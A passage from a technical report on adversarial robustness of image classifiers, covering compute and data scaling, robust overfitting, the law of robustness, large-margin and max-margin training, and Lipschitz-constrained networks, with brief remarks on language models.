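The published values are rounded, so an entry may be off by about a point, but the trends are still clear. Each thousandfold increase in compute adds fewer points than the one before, and matching the gain from better images takes a larger increase in compute as the starting amount grows. At 10²¹ FLOP, perfect images would add about five points, roughly as much as a hundredfold increase in compute with current images. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they would add about as much as unlimited compute would with current images.

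Bartoldson and colleagues put human performance at about 90% and estimate that a network would need roughly 10³⁰ FLOP to match it, even with unlimited perfect data. That would take 25,000 H100 GPUs about 3,000 years. This estimate is much less certain than the finding of diminishing returns. The runs behind the fit used between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the estimate lies more than nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. It is also sensitive to the height of the floor, because human accuracy lies almost exactly where the curve flattens out. A one-point shift in the plateau there can change the required compute a thousandfold or put the target out of reach. The team's more complicated formula gives a floor of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the plateau to about 87%, below human performance.

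### How people do on the same images

A plateau below 100% might come from a flaw in the formula or from the test itself. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked images that their best network got wrong to three members of their own research group and to GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

People correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. They did about 25 points better on the clean versions of the 2,629 images but still missed more than a tenth of them, so about a third of their errors on the attacked versions would have occurred without any attack.

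The other errors arose because the attack had changed what the picture shows. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, GPT-4 included, named the right class, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A change of 8/255 usually leaves the subject of a photograph recognisable, but an attack on a robust network searches for the exceptions. One picture of a horse had come to look like a dog, and labelling such a picture "dog" cannot fairly be counted as an error.

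This lowers the target from 100% to about 90%, but the network is still about 17 points below the human raters, with or without the invalid images. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the raters' from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The 90% figure comes from only three people in the same research group. It also doesn't measure human robustness, because the attack searched for changes that would fool the network rather than a person. A different network would have produced different images. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks deceived people more often than attacks on ordinary ones, so the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve.

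### A more pessimistic estimate

In 2023 Debenedetti and colleagues had trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether they added a million synthetic images. They divided the runs into groups by compute, took the best AutoAttack accuracy in each and fitted a power law:

$$\text{accuracy}\ \propto\ \text{compute}^{\,0.01}$$

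Under this law, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by 1.023, so a network at 60% would reach about 61.4%. Under Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP with the best available images adds about three percentage points.

Much of the difference probably comes from the data. Debenedetti and colleagues never used more than a million synthetic images, so additional compute went into larger networks, stronger attacks and more passes over the same images. Their own results support this explanation. When they trained a model to predict robust accuracy from the settings of a run, the use of synthetic data, the choice of loss and the number of parameters mattered most. With synthetic images, network size made more difference and accuracy rose faster with compute.

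Their best network reached only 60.14%. When they repeated a published recipe that was supposed to give 63.58%, they got 59.92%, even after carefully checking their code and settings. The 3.7-point shortfall is more than twice the gain their power law predicts from ten times the compute, so small implementation details can matter more than a large difference in compute. They fitted the law to the best of these runs, so it may understate what a well-tuned program can do.

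The 2024 record still stood in June 2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and that of Wang and colleagues as fifth. A month later, *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the list, none of them published after 2024. Fewer teams may be submitting models, so two years without a new record is only weak evidence that 74% is close to a limit. It is also consistent with the prediction that further gains take a lot of compute.

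### Why robustness needs more data

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, described a simple classification problem in which one training example is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Each input is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. Inputs in the positive class are a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s plus random noise, and those in the negative class are the same pattern with its signs flipped, plus noise. The noise in each number has a standard deviation σ proportional to the fourth root of d, so when d is large, the noise in any single position is typically much larger than the pattern's +1 or −1.

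A learner with one labelled example can use it as an estimate of the pattern. It classifies a new input by multiplying the input and the estimate position by position and adding up the products. The estimate is poor in every position, but most of the noise cancels over d positions, so the classifier is accurate.

An attacker who can change each number by ε prevents this cancellation by moving each number against the sign of the learner's weight in that position, which makes the effects of the noise in the weights add up. The attack shifts the score by about ε × σ × d, while the pattern contributes about d. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the classifier withstands the attack only if ε × σ/√n is less than about 1. The number of examples must therefore grow in proportion to ε²σ², that is, to ε²√d.

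No other learning method can do much better. According to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024), Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs at least on the order of ε²√d/log d examples, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the inputs have a hundred times as many dimensions, robustness takes somewhat less than ten times as many examples, while a single example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

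Prach and Lampert constructed a case in which the gap is exponential. Each input has d − 1 large features, each randomly +1 or −1. The label is an arbitrary function of these features, so knowing it for one combination doesn't help predict it for the others. A last feature has a tiny value whose sign is always the correct label, so an ordinary learner can classify every input from that sign alone. A perfectly robust classifier also exists, since one could look up the label for each combination of large features. But because an attacker can set the last feature to zero, a robust learner has to know the label for every combination.

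With 50,000 training examples and 23 features, there are about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them and the learner must guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages less than 51%. This is a worst case because it assumes that labels are assigned to combinations arbitrarily, which isn't true of photographs.

CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure, though. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Removing the 512 directions with the most variation left only 2% of the total variance, yet an ordinary network trained on what remained reached 85% accuracy. Small perturbations can erase such faint signals, so a robust network can't rely on them. In another experiment, they kept the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones but removed those in between. An ordinary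 network still reached 86%, but certified robust accuracy fell from 62% to 35%.

To measure the effect of data directly, they trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 on parts of CIFAR-10. When they halved the training set, they doubled the number of passes over it to keep compute the same. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255. Longer training on a fixed set helped much less, and the gains shrank as training continued.

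Continuing at that rate from 62% to nearly 97% certified accuracy would take seven more doublings, or 6.4 million images, but this projection is too optimistic because the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as they did on MNIST. When Prach and Lampert went beyond the 50,000 real images by using up to a million synthetic ones, accuracy kept rising, but the gains shrank when the network stayed the same size.

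These results come from proofs of robustness to small perturbations, measured in Euclidean distance, while those of Bartoldson and colleagues come from attacks with much larger perturbations. Both teams found that the training sets were too small for their networks. This makes it less likely that the need for more data is specific to adversarial training.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

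When a network has too little training data, its robustness on new images declines during training. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described this decline, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). One remedy is to stop training early. Debenedetti and colleagues, for example, tested their networks with a 40-step attack during training and used the results to decide when to stop.

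Prach and Lampert trained two networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for 3,000 passes over the training images, without the usual random cropping and flipping. One provably withstood nearly all perturbations of Euclidean length 1 on those images, about seven times the usual length, but did much worse on test images at every length. Having too few parameters cannot explain this gap, because the network had enough to fit all 50,000 training images robustly, though it might have too few for a much larger set.

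The architecture's design was not the problem either. Prach and Lampert built a network that reached either 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified robustness or 76.8% clean accuracy with 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending on a single number in the loss. They could not get high clean accuracy and high certified robustness at the same time.

In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Yair Carmon and colleagues found that training on additional unlabelled images made networks considerably more robust. An ordinary classifier first labels these images. Although it is easy to fool, the images haven't been altered to fool it, so most of its labels are correct. Adversarial training then uses the images like any others.

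Later teams replaced collected images with generated ones. Wang and colleagues found that better diffusion models produced more robust classifiers, in line with the quality terms in the formula above. Bartoldson and colleagues trained one network on 300 million synthetic images and no real ones, using each image only once. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, higher than the previous best model, which was trained on both real and synthetic images.

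A network that sees each image once has little opportunity to memorise it, which removes the main cause of robust overfitting. Adding synthetic images helps only up to a limit set by their quality. With the best generator in the study, the formula levels off at 84%, however many images the generator supplies. Generating the images also takes compute, which neither scaling study includes in its totals. Debenedetti and colleagues consider this compute negligible because many training runs can share the same images.

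### The law of robustness

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a model needs to fit its training data smoothly. Fitting n data points takes about n parameters. Fitting them with a function whose Lipschitz constant stays moderate takes about n × d, where d is the number of dimensions of the input. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters that fits n noisy points has

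$$L\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

CIFAR-10 images have dimension d = 3,072. A model with one parameter per training image would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55, while one with 3,072 parameters per image, or 154 million in all, could have a constant near 1. The law implies that a much smaller model cannot represent such a smooth function, but it does not guarantee that training will find one in a model this large.

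The law assumes that the labels contain noise, meaning variation that the input does not predict, and that the model partly memorises the training labels, fitting them more closely than the noise level allows on new data. It also assumes that small changes to the parameters do not change the function greatly. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, a condition under which any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all of them. Data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere has this property.

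The factor d comes from isoperimetry, which makes a smooth function nearly constant on typical inputs. Such a function is very unlikely to match n random labels, and the probability shrinks exponentially in n × d/L². The number of different functions a model with p parameters can represent grows roughly exponentially in p. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about n × d/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

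The law therefore concerns memorising and does not set a minimum size for every robust classifier. The largest run of Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million distinct images, so n × d is about 920 billion, 2,500 times the number of parameters in their network. This does not contradict the law, because the network did not have to fit noise in the labels of images it saw once or twice. The relevant d may also be far smaller than the number of pixel values. Prach and Lampert estimate from the distances between neighbouring images that CIFAR-10 has an intrinsic dimension of about 28.

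Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took up that question for squared error. Let σ² be the noise level, which no function can beat on new inputs. Suppose a model has an average training error of t, below σ², and a Lipschitz constant of L. An attacker who moves an input by ρ can shift the output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most (√t + Lρ)², and

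$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\ \ \ge\ \ \sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{t}+L\rho\big)^2$$

For example, with σ² = 0.25, t = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09 and the test error is at least 0.25, a gap of at least 0.16. A smooth model that memorises noisy labels still fits them under attack, which makes its training results misleading. Robust overfitting can arise this way.

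From such gaps More and colleagues derive lower bounds on L. For all smooth functions together, the bound is of order n^(1/d), the same as earlier work had found without assuming isoperimetry. For 50,000 images with 3,072 values each, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound barely grows with the amount of data. For functions with a small loss under attack, the bound also depends on the perturbation and weakens as it grows. Neither bound depends on the number of parameters, which enters only under a further assumption such as isoperimetry. The advice to build larger models for the sake of smoothness therefore depends on a property that nobody has established for most real data. More and colleagues report no experiments and leave classification with the usual loss to future work.

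Applying the law to text raises more problems. Text consists of discrete tokens, which have distances between them only once a model has turned them into vectors. Training adjusts those vectors, so it can change the distances along with the function, and a bound on L in one model's vector space means little in another's. It is also unclear what d should be for a passage of text, or whether the vectors satisfy isoperimetry. A naive calculation with 3.3 trillion training tokens and a d of only 1,000 gives an n × d of 3.3 × 10¹⁵, nearly a million times the 3.8 billion parameters of the model in the Commission's example. The law does not imply that a robust language model would need that many parameters, because a model that sees most of its training text once does not memorise every token.

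## Large-margin training

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attacks. Large-margin training instead puts an estimate of each training example's distance to the decision boundary into the loss. If that estimate is accurate and easy to compute, a network could become robust with little more computation than ordinary training requires. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) designed such a loss in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* and used it on networks as large as an ImageNet classifier.

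### From support vector machines to deep networks

The idea comes from the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. With two classes, it computes a score g(x) = w·x + b and predicts one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. The boundary is the flat surface where g(x) = 0, and the shortest way there runs straight along w. Each unit of distance in that direction changes the score by ‖w‖, so the distance is

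$$d(x)=\frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert_2}$$

Multiplying w and b by the same number does not move the boundary. The SVM removes this freedom by requiring every training example's score to have the correct sign and an absolute value of at least 1. The nearest examples then lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖, and training maximises that distance by minimising ‖w‖. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) explains that, among linear classifiers that separate the training data, the one with the largest margin is also the most robust.

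A deep network has no single w. Its slope differs from point to point and its boundary bends, so the distance is the solution of a search problem:

$$d(x)=\min_{\delta}\lVert\delta\rVert_p\quad\text{such that}\quad f_i(x+\delta)=f_j(x+\delta)$$

Here f_i and f_j are the logits of two classes, and p denotes the norm. No general formula solves this problem.

Ordinary training does little to enlarge the margin. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) reviews proofs that gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss leads linear networks to the largest possible margin when the classes are separable. But the gap to that maximum shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving the gap left after 10,000 steps would take about 100 million steps.

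### The linearised margin

Elsayed and colleagues replaced each logit with a straight-line approximation at the training example. Write g = f_i − f_j for the logit gap. The approximate gap after a change δ is g(x) + δ·∇g(x), and it reaches zero when δ·∇g(x) = −g(x). By Hölder's inequality, the product δ·∇g(x) can't exceed ‖δ‖_p × ‖∇g(x)‖_q in size, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some direction attains this limit. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length

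$$\tilde d(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)-f_j(x)|}{\lVert\nabla_x f_i(x)-\nabla_x f_j(x)\rVert_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is the dual norm, which is the Euclidean norm for Euclidean distance and the sum of the absolute values for a limit on the change to each pixel. For a linear classifier, the formula gives the SVM's distance exactly.

Suppose two classes have logits f₁ = 3x₁ + x₂² and f₂ = 5, and the input is (1, 2). The logit gap is 3 + 4 − 5 = 2, and its gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The estimated Euclidean distance to the decision boundary is the gap divided by this length, 2/5 = 0.40, while the true distance is 0.42. If the attacker may change each coordinate by up to the same amount, the estimate is 2/(3 + 4), or about 0.29, and the true distance is 0.30.

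The estimate can also be badly wrong. Suppose the gap is tanh(10x), an S-shaped curve that crosses zero at x = 0 and flattens out near 1. At x = 0.3, the gap is 0.995 and the slope is 0.099, so the estimated distance is about 10, more than thirty times the true distance of 0.3. A network can thus appear to have a large margin because the gap is flat at the training examples and steep just beyond them. The estimate can also be too small, and *The Missing Margin* (2023) cites evidence that the linear estimate probably falls well short of the true distance in practice.

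### The loss and its shortcuts

For an example with correct class y, the loss charges each rival class i

$$\max\Big\{0,\ \gamma+\frac{f_i(x)-f_y(x)}{\lVert\nabla_x f_i(x)-\nabla_x f_y(x)\rVert_q}\Big\}$$

where γ is the distance the user wants. With γ = 1, a correctly classified example at an estimated distance of 0.4 costs 0.6, and a misclassified one at the same distance costs 1.4, because it has to cross the boundary first. The program then adds up the charges for all rivals or takes the largest.

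The same formula works at a hidden layer, with the layer's output in place of x and the gradient taken with respect to that output. Elsayed and colleagues found that applying the loss to several layers at once, including the input, worked better in all their tests than applying it to the input alone. However, a larger margin at a hidden layer does not necessarily make the network more robust to changes in the input. If one layer multiplies its output by ten and the next divides by ten, the margin between them grows tenfold while the network computes the same function.

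Three shortcuts make the loss practical to compute. On ImageNet, the program considers only the highest-scoring of the 999 incorrect classes, since adding more increased computation without improving results. One backward pass computes the gradients for all the chosen layers. The program also treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the weights, which avoids computing second derivatives. On MNIST, this made little difference to accuracy and saved a lot of GPU memory.

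With the denominator fixed, however, gradient descent acts only to increase the logit gap, not directly to make the network less steep, so simply scaling up the logits counts as an improvement.

Computing the margin against one rival class adds one backward pass to the input, so a training step takes four of the units used for adversarial training, compared with three for ordinary training. Elsayed and colleagues measured 20% to 60% more training time, with ImageNet at the upper end, and no extra computation at run time. Seven-step adversarial training takes 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training.

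### What the loss achieved

Elsayed and colleagues first tested large-margin training without attacks, using wrong labels or small training sets. On MNIST, they replaced up to 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones. At 80%, a network trained for Euclidean margins classified 96.4% of test digits correctly, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. With only 68 training images, the best margin network was about 3.7 points more accurate than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, two of the margin losses improved accuracy by 4% to 10% with wrong labels, and one improved it by 2.5% when the network trained on 5% or 1% of the data. With full, correctly labeled training sets, margin training and ordinary training were about equally accurate.

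For robustness they used FGSM and an iterative version, which is PGD without the random start. They made the adversarial examples either on the network under attack or on a separate, ordinarily trained one:

| Dataset and attack, ε = 0.1 | Ordinary training | Margin training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, iterative, examples from another network | 67% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, iterative, examples from another network | – | about 14 points higher |
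| ImageNet, FGSM on the network itself | 33% | 44% |

The ImageNet row shows that the attack was weak, since an undefended classifier kept 33% accuracy at a budget of 0.1. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier kept only 27.6% at a much smaller budget of 4/255, or about 0.016. The margin network did pass one check for gradient masking, since adversarial examples made against another network reduced its accuracy less (to 59%) than examples made against the margin network itself.

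The estimated distances in one CIFAR-10 run also suggest a modest effect. Margin training raised the average distance at the input from about 70 to about 100, in input units. The target γ in these experiments was at least 5,000, so almost every example still contributed to the loss when training ended.

*Does simple trump complex?* (2025) later retested the loss on VGG-16, an older image classifier. Every version beat ordinary training under weaker attacks, but none did under AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks. Replacing the hinge with an exponential loss raised accuracy by 34.97% under one of AutoAttack's components, a version of PGD that increases the cross-entropy loss, but not under the full set. Larger logits could produce this pattern. When the correct logit leads by 200, the cross-entropy gradient is so small that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and an attack that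 relies on it stalls.

A more accurate estimate of the distance did not help in the retest either. DyART, a later method that includes the gradient of the margin itself in the weight update, greatly raised accuracy under AutoAttack, with a larger drop in clean accuracy. The direction of the weight update may therefore matter more than the precision of the distance used in the loss.

### Max-margin adversarial training

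Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, worked out how to move the real boundary. Let δ* be the shortest change that flips the prediction on x, and let ℓ be the highest other logit minus the correct one, so that ℓ = 0 on the boundary. For Euclidean distance and a smooth network, their result amounts to

$$\nabla_\theta\, d(x)=-\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\ell(x+\delta^*)}{\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta^*)\rVert_2}$$

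Lowering ℓ at the boundary point therefore moves the boundary away from x. The formula resembles the linearised margin that Elsayed and colleagues used, but its gradients are computed at the boundary point rather than at the clean image.

Finding δ* exactly is infeasible, so max-margin adversarial training (MMA) approximates it. For each correctly classified image, MMA runs ten steps of PGD, using the distance it found for that image in the previous epoch as the perturbation budget. It then runs ten steps of binary search along the resulting direction to get close to the point where the prediction flips. If the distance to that point is below a limit d_max, the network trains on the point. For misclassified images, MMA uses ordinary training.

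Ding and colleagues also used MMA to explain when a fixed budget works. If the budget is smaller than an image's margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on that margin. If the budget is larger, training lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, and the boundary may move in either direction. To test this, they tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After PGD training with a Euclidean budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA. The fixed budget had made easy images more robust but left many hard ones near the boundary.

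All the CIFAR-10 networks below faced 320 PGD attacks per image, some computed on the network itself and the rest on other networks:

| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| PGD at 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| PGD, budget raised gradually to 24/255 | 58.4% | 49.1% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
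| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 1.4% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 3.6% |

MMA's main advantage is that the user doesn't have to choose the budget well. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by four points, while raising the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. At 24/255, PGD training failed completely unless the budget grew gradually. TRADES was better than MMA up to 12/255 and slightly worse beyond that.

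Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the MMA network with d_max = 32/255 fell from 47.2% to 41.4% at 8/255. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 44.0% in the same evaluation, so MMA lost its small lead. The cross-entropy version of PGD had left the MMA network at 50.1%, and most of the further drop came from an attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits. Ding and colleagues had seen a related problem in networks trained only on boundary points. The loss around each image was so flat that PGD often failed, so they added the clean images to the training loss. But MMA's accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 fell by only 0.1 points under AutoAttack, and on MNIST it kept 91.4% at a budget of 0.3, compared with 88.5% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

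MMA also takes more compute than the linearised loss. Ten PGD steps take 20 units, ten forward passes for the interval search take 10, and training on both the clean image and the boundary point takes 6. The total of 36 units is 12 times the compute of an ordinary step, compared with 7.7 times for ten-step PGD training. The actual factor for MMA is somewhat lower, because misclassified images skip the search.

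### Margins and accuracy on new data

The gains with few images and wrong labels fit an older theory in which large margins help a classifier generalise, meaning that it does about as well on new data as on its training data. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind for deep networks. With high probability over the choice of n training examples, and leaving out logarithmic factors and a small term that shrinks as n grows,

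$$\Pr[\text{error on a new input}]\ \lesssim\ \widehat{R}_\gamma+\frac{\lVert X\rVert_2\,R}{\gamma\,n},\qquad R=\Big(\prod_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i\big(b_i/s_i\big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The first term, R̂_γ, is the share of training examples whose output margin is at most γ. ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values. For layer i, s_i is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, and b_i is the sum of the lengths of its rows. This form of the bound holds for ReLU networks. It implies that a network should do well on new inputs if it classifies most training examples with a large output margin relative to the product of its layers' spectral norms.

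Bartlett and colleagues showed why that division matters by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with real labels and once with random ones. The raw output margins looked similar. After division by the complexity R and the size of the data, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller, as expected for a network that has only memorised its training data.

The product of spectral norms is also the Lipschitz bound L in the certified radius M/(√2 L). A network with very large normalised margins on its training examples would therefore be provably robust on those examples as well as likely to generalise. But the theorem covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker's inputs do not come from that distribution. Low test error does not require large normalised margins either, since ordinary classifiers are accurate even though their certified radii are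 too small to be useful. Bartlett and colleagues used the bound to compare networks and left open whether it could suggest a defence. Their one test of stability used random noise, which changed the prediction for 5.86% of the CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins and 0.04% of those with high margins.

Measured input margins are also a poor guide to test accuracy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) compared many networks trained on the same data and found no consistent relationship between the two. In two sets of networks, larger margins went with slightly lower accuracy. The paper also found that wrongly labelled training examples reduce the margins of correctly labelled ones, so cleaning the labels might improve robustness without a special loss function.

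### Margins for next-token prediction

A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so every prediction has tens of thousands of rival classes. Using only the strongest rival, as on ImageNet, avoids most of the extra computation. The number of predictions in a text is a larger problem. In a batch of images, each logit gap depends on a single image, so one backward pass gives every image its own gradient. In a language model, each prediction depends on all the preceding tokens, so a backward pass from all positions at once returns only the sum of their gradients, and computing a separate margin for each position takes a separate pass. For a text of 2,000 tokens, these passes would add about 1,000 units of computation per token to the usual three. A developer could instead measure the margin at one random position per text, which adds at most one unit per token.

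Calculating the margin at the last hidden layer takes very little compute. The logits are linear functions of that layer's output, so the SVM formula gives the exact distance to the decision boundary. But a large margin at that layer doesn't limit how far a change in the prompt can move the layer's output.

It is also unclear which input distance should define the margin. The nearest boundary point in the space of token vectors usually does not correspond to any token, so an attacker who can only type text cannot use it. The number of changed tokens measures edits that such an attacker can make, but it has no gradient. A small margin in changed tokens may also be correct, because adding the word "not" to a question should often change the answer.

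The correct class is also harder to define. Suppose a phrase in the training text continues with "door" 60% of the time and "window" 40% of the time. Cross-entropy training teaches the model those frequencies, which correspond to a logit gap of about 0.4. A hinge loss that requires a gap of 1 in favour of whichever word occurs is minimised when the logit for "door" is exactly 1 higher, which gives "door" a probability of 73%. If the required gap is 5, the probability rises to 99.3%. The model learns to predict the most common continuation and loses the information that another is nearly as common.

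A margin between acceptable and unacceptable responses would avoid this problem, but there are far too many possible responses to sort into two classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Text classifiers with a few fixed labels do not have this difficulty.

Developers use margin losses when they fine-tune language models on human preferences. SimPO, a method that Yu Meng, Mengzhou Xia and Danqi Chen published in 2024, trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It trains the model to give the preferred response a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a chosen margin. This is an output margin, like those that Guo and Zhang describe in face and speech recognition. SimPO does not alter the prompts during training, so a model can meet the margin on every training pair and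 still give the rejected response when an attacker rewords the request.

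## Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers

A Lipschitz bound can be used to prove robustness because it limits the slope everywhere, whereas the linearised margin uses only the slope at each training image. In 2018 the bounds for most trained networks were too loose to prove anything useful. Researchers have since learned to build networks with nearly exact bounds, and by January 2026 the largest of these had two billion parameters. That network's certificates still cover only very small changes to an image, and it is much less accurate than ordinary classifiers.

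### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a Lipschitz bound for each part of a network. These bounds multiply when one part feeds into the next, and add when the network sums the outputs of two parts. In a residual network, each block adds the output of its layers to its own input. Even if those layers have a bound of only 0.5, the block has a bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and ten such blocks in a row have a bound of about 58.

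The bound for a linear layer is its spectral norm, which the team estimated by power iteration. The program multiplies a random vector by the weight matrix and then by its transpose, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. The vector turns towards the direction that the matrix stretches most. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves another unchanged, starting with equal coordinates gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00. One repetition per weight update is enough during training, because the weights change little between updates and the program reuses the last vector. These estimates approach the true value from below, which could make a certificate invalid, so the team also derived a correction that makes the estimate an upper bound with very high probability.

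They also included batch normalisation, which earlier methods had ignored. This common layer divides each channel by its spread and multiplies it by a learned factor. If a penalty halves the weights of the preceding layer, the spread halves too, so the division restores the original scale and the penalty has no effect.

For example, suppose the correct logit is 3, the highest rival is 2, L is 2 and the required radius c is 0.5. Adding √2 × c × L raises the rival to 3.41, so the loss treats the image as misclassified. Training can correct this by widening the gap between the logits or by lowering L.

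In a small network, this produced the median certified radius of 1.02 reported earlier. If an attacker can change every pixel, that radius guarantees safety only for changes of up to 0.036 per pixel. A much slower method by Zico Kolter and Eric Wong certified more than 94% of examples at 0.1 per pixel with the same network.

Tsuzuku and colleagues then trained a 16-layer WideResNet on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Under an attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, accuracy rose from 21.0% with ordinary training to 55.1% with theirs, while clean accuracy fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The certified radii were much smaller than the attack budget, with a median of 0.029, about a fifth of the usual test budget of 36/255. A modified network reached a median radius of 0.08, but its clean accuracy was only 86%.

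### Why orthogonal layers give tight bounds

A two-layer example shows why products of layer bounds are loose. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. With ten such pairs, the bound grows to about a million while the true constant remains 1.

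Dividing each matrix by its spectral norm doesn't make the certificates useful. Each layer then leaves one coordinate unchanged and divides the other by four, so a pair of layers divides both by four. After ten pairs the Lipschitz bound is 1, but the network has shrunk every difference between inputs by a factor of about a million, and the output margins shrink with them.

An orthogonal matrix avoids both problems. It satisfies WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

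$$\lVert Wx\rVert^2=x^\top W^\top W x=\lVert x\rVert^2$$

An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector it multiplies. The product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the Lipschitz bound of 1 is exact at any depth. This holds fully only for layers with at least as many outputs as inputs. As Luo and colleagues point out, a layer with fewer outputs has to discard some directions, although its Lipschitz constant can still be exactly 1.

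Training seems to make layers nearly orthogonal even when their design doesn't require it. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports this result at the end of training for several kinds of layer that only limit how much the distance between inputs can be stretched.

### Three ways to impose the constraint

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, used a penalty. For every weight matrix W, they added to the loss

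$$R(W)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert W^\top W-I\rVert_F^2$$

Here ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with β and the learning rate both at 1/2, changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2. Over four such steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

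In practice, though, the penalty competes with the classification loss, and only a few such steps are practical after each update. The matrices end up close to orthogonal, but with no guarantee. If each of twenty layers stretches some direction by 10%, their combined Lipschitz bound is 1.1^20, or about 6.7.

Cisse and colleagues reported that Parseval networks were notably more accurate on adversarial examples, with no loss of clean accuracy. But when Tsuzuku and colleagues compared methods on SVHN, a Parseval network kept only 17.9% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.5, slightly less than an ordinarily trained network. They attribute this partly to batch normalisation, which cancelled the penalty on the weights.

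Reparameterisation builds the constraint into the layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses a matrix Φ(θ) that meets the constraint whatever θ is. In spectral normalisation, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018 for image generators, Φ(θ) is θ divided by its spectral norm. This caps the largest singular value at 1, but the others can be much smaller, as in the example above. Power iteration usually underestimates the spectral norm of θ, so the norm of Φ(θ) can slightly exceed 1, and a certified radius that assumes a norm of exactly 1 is then too large.

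The Cayley map produces an orthogonal matrix:

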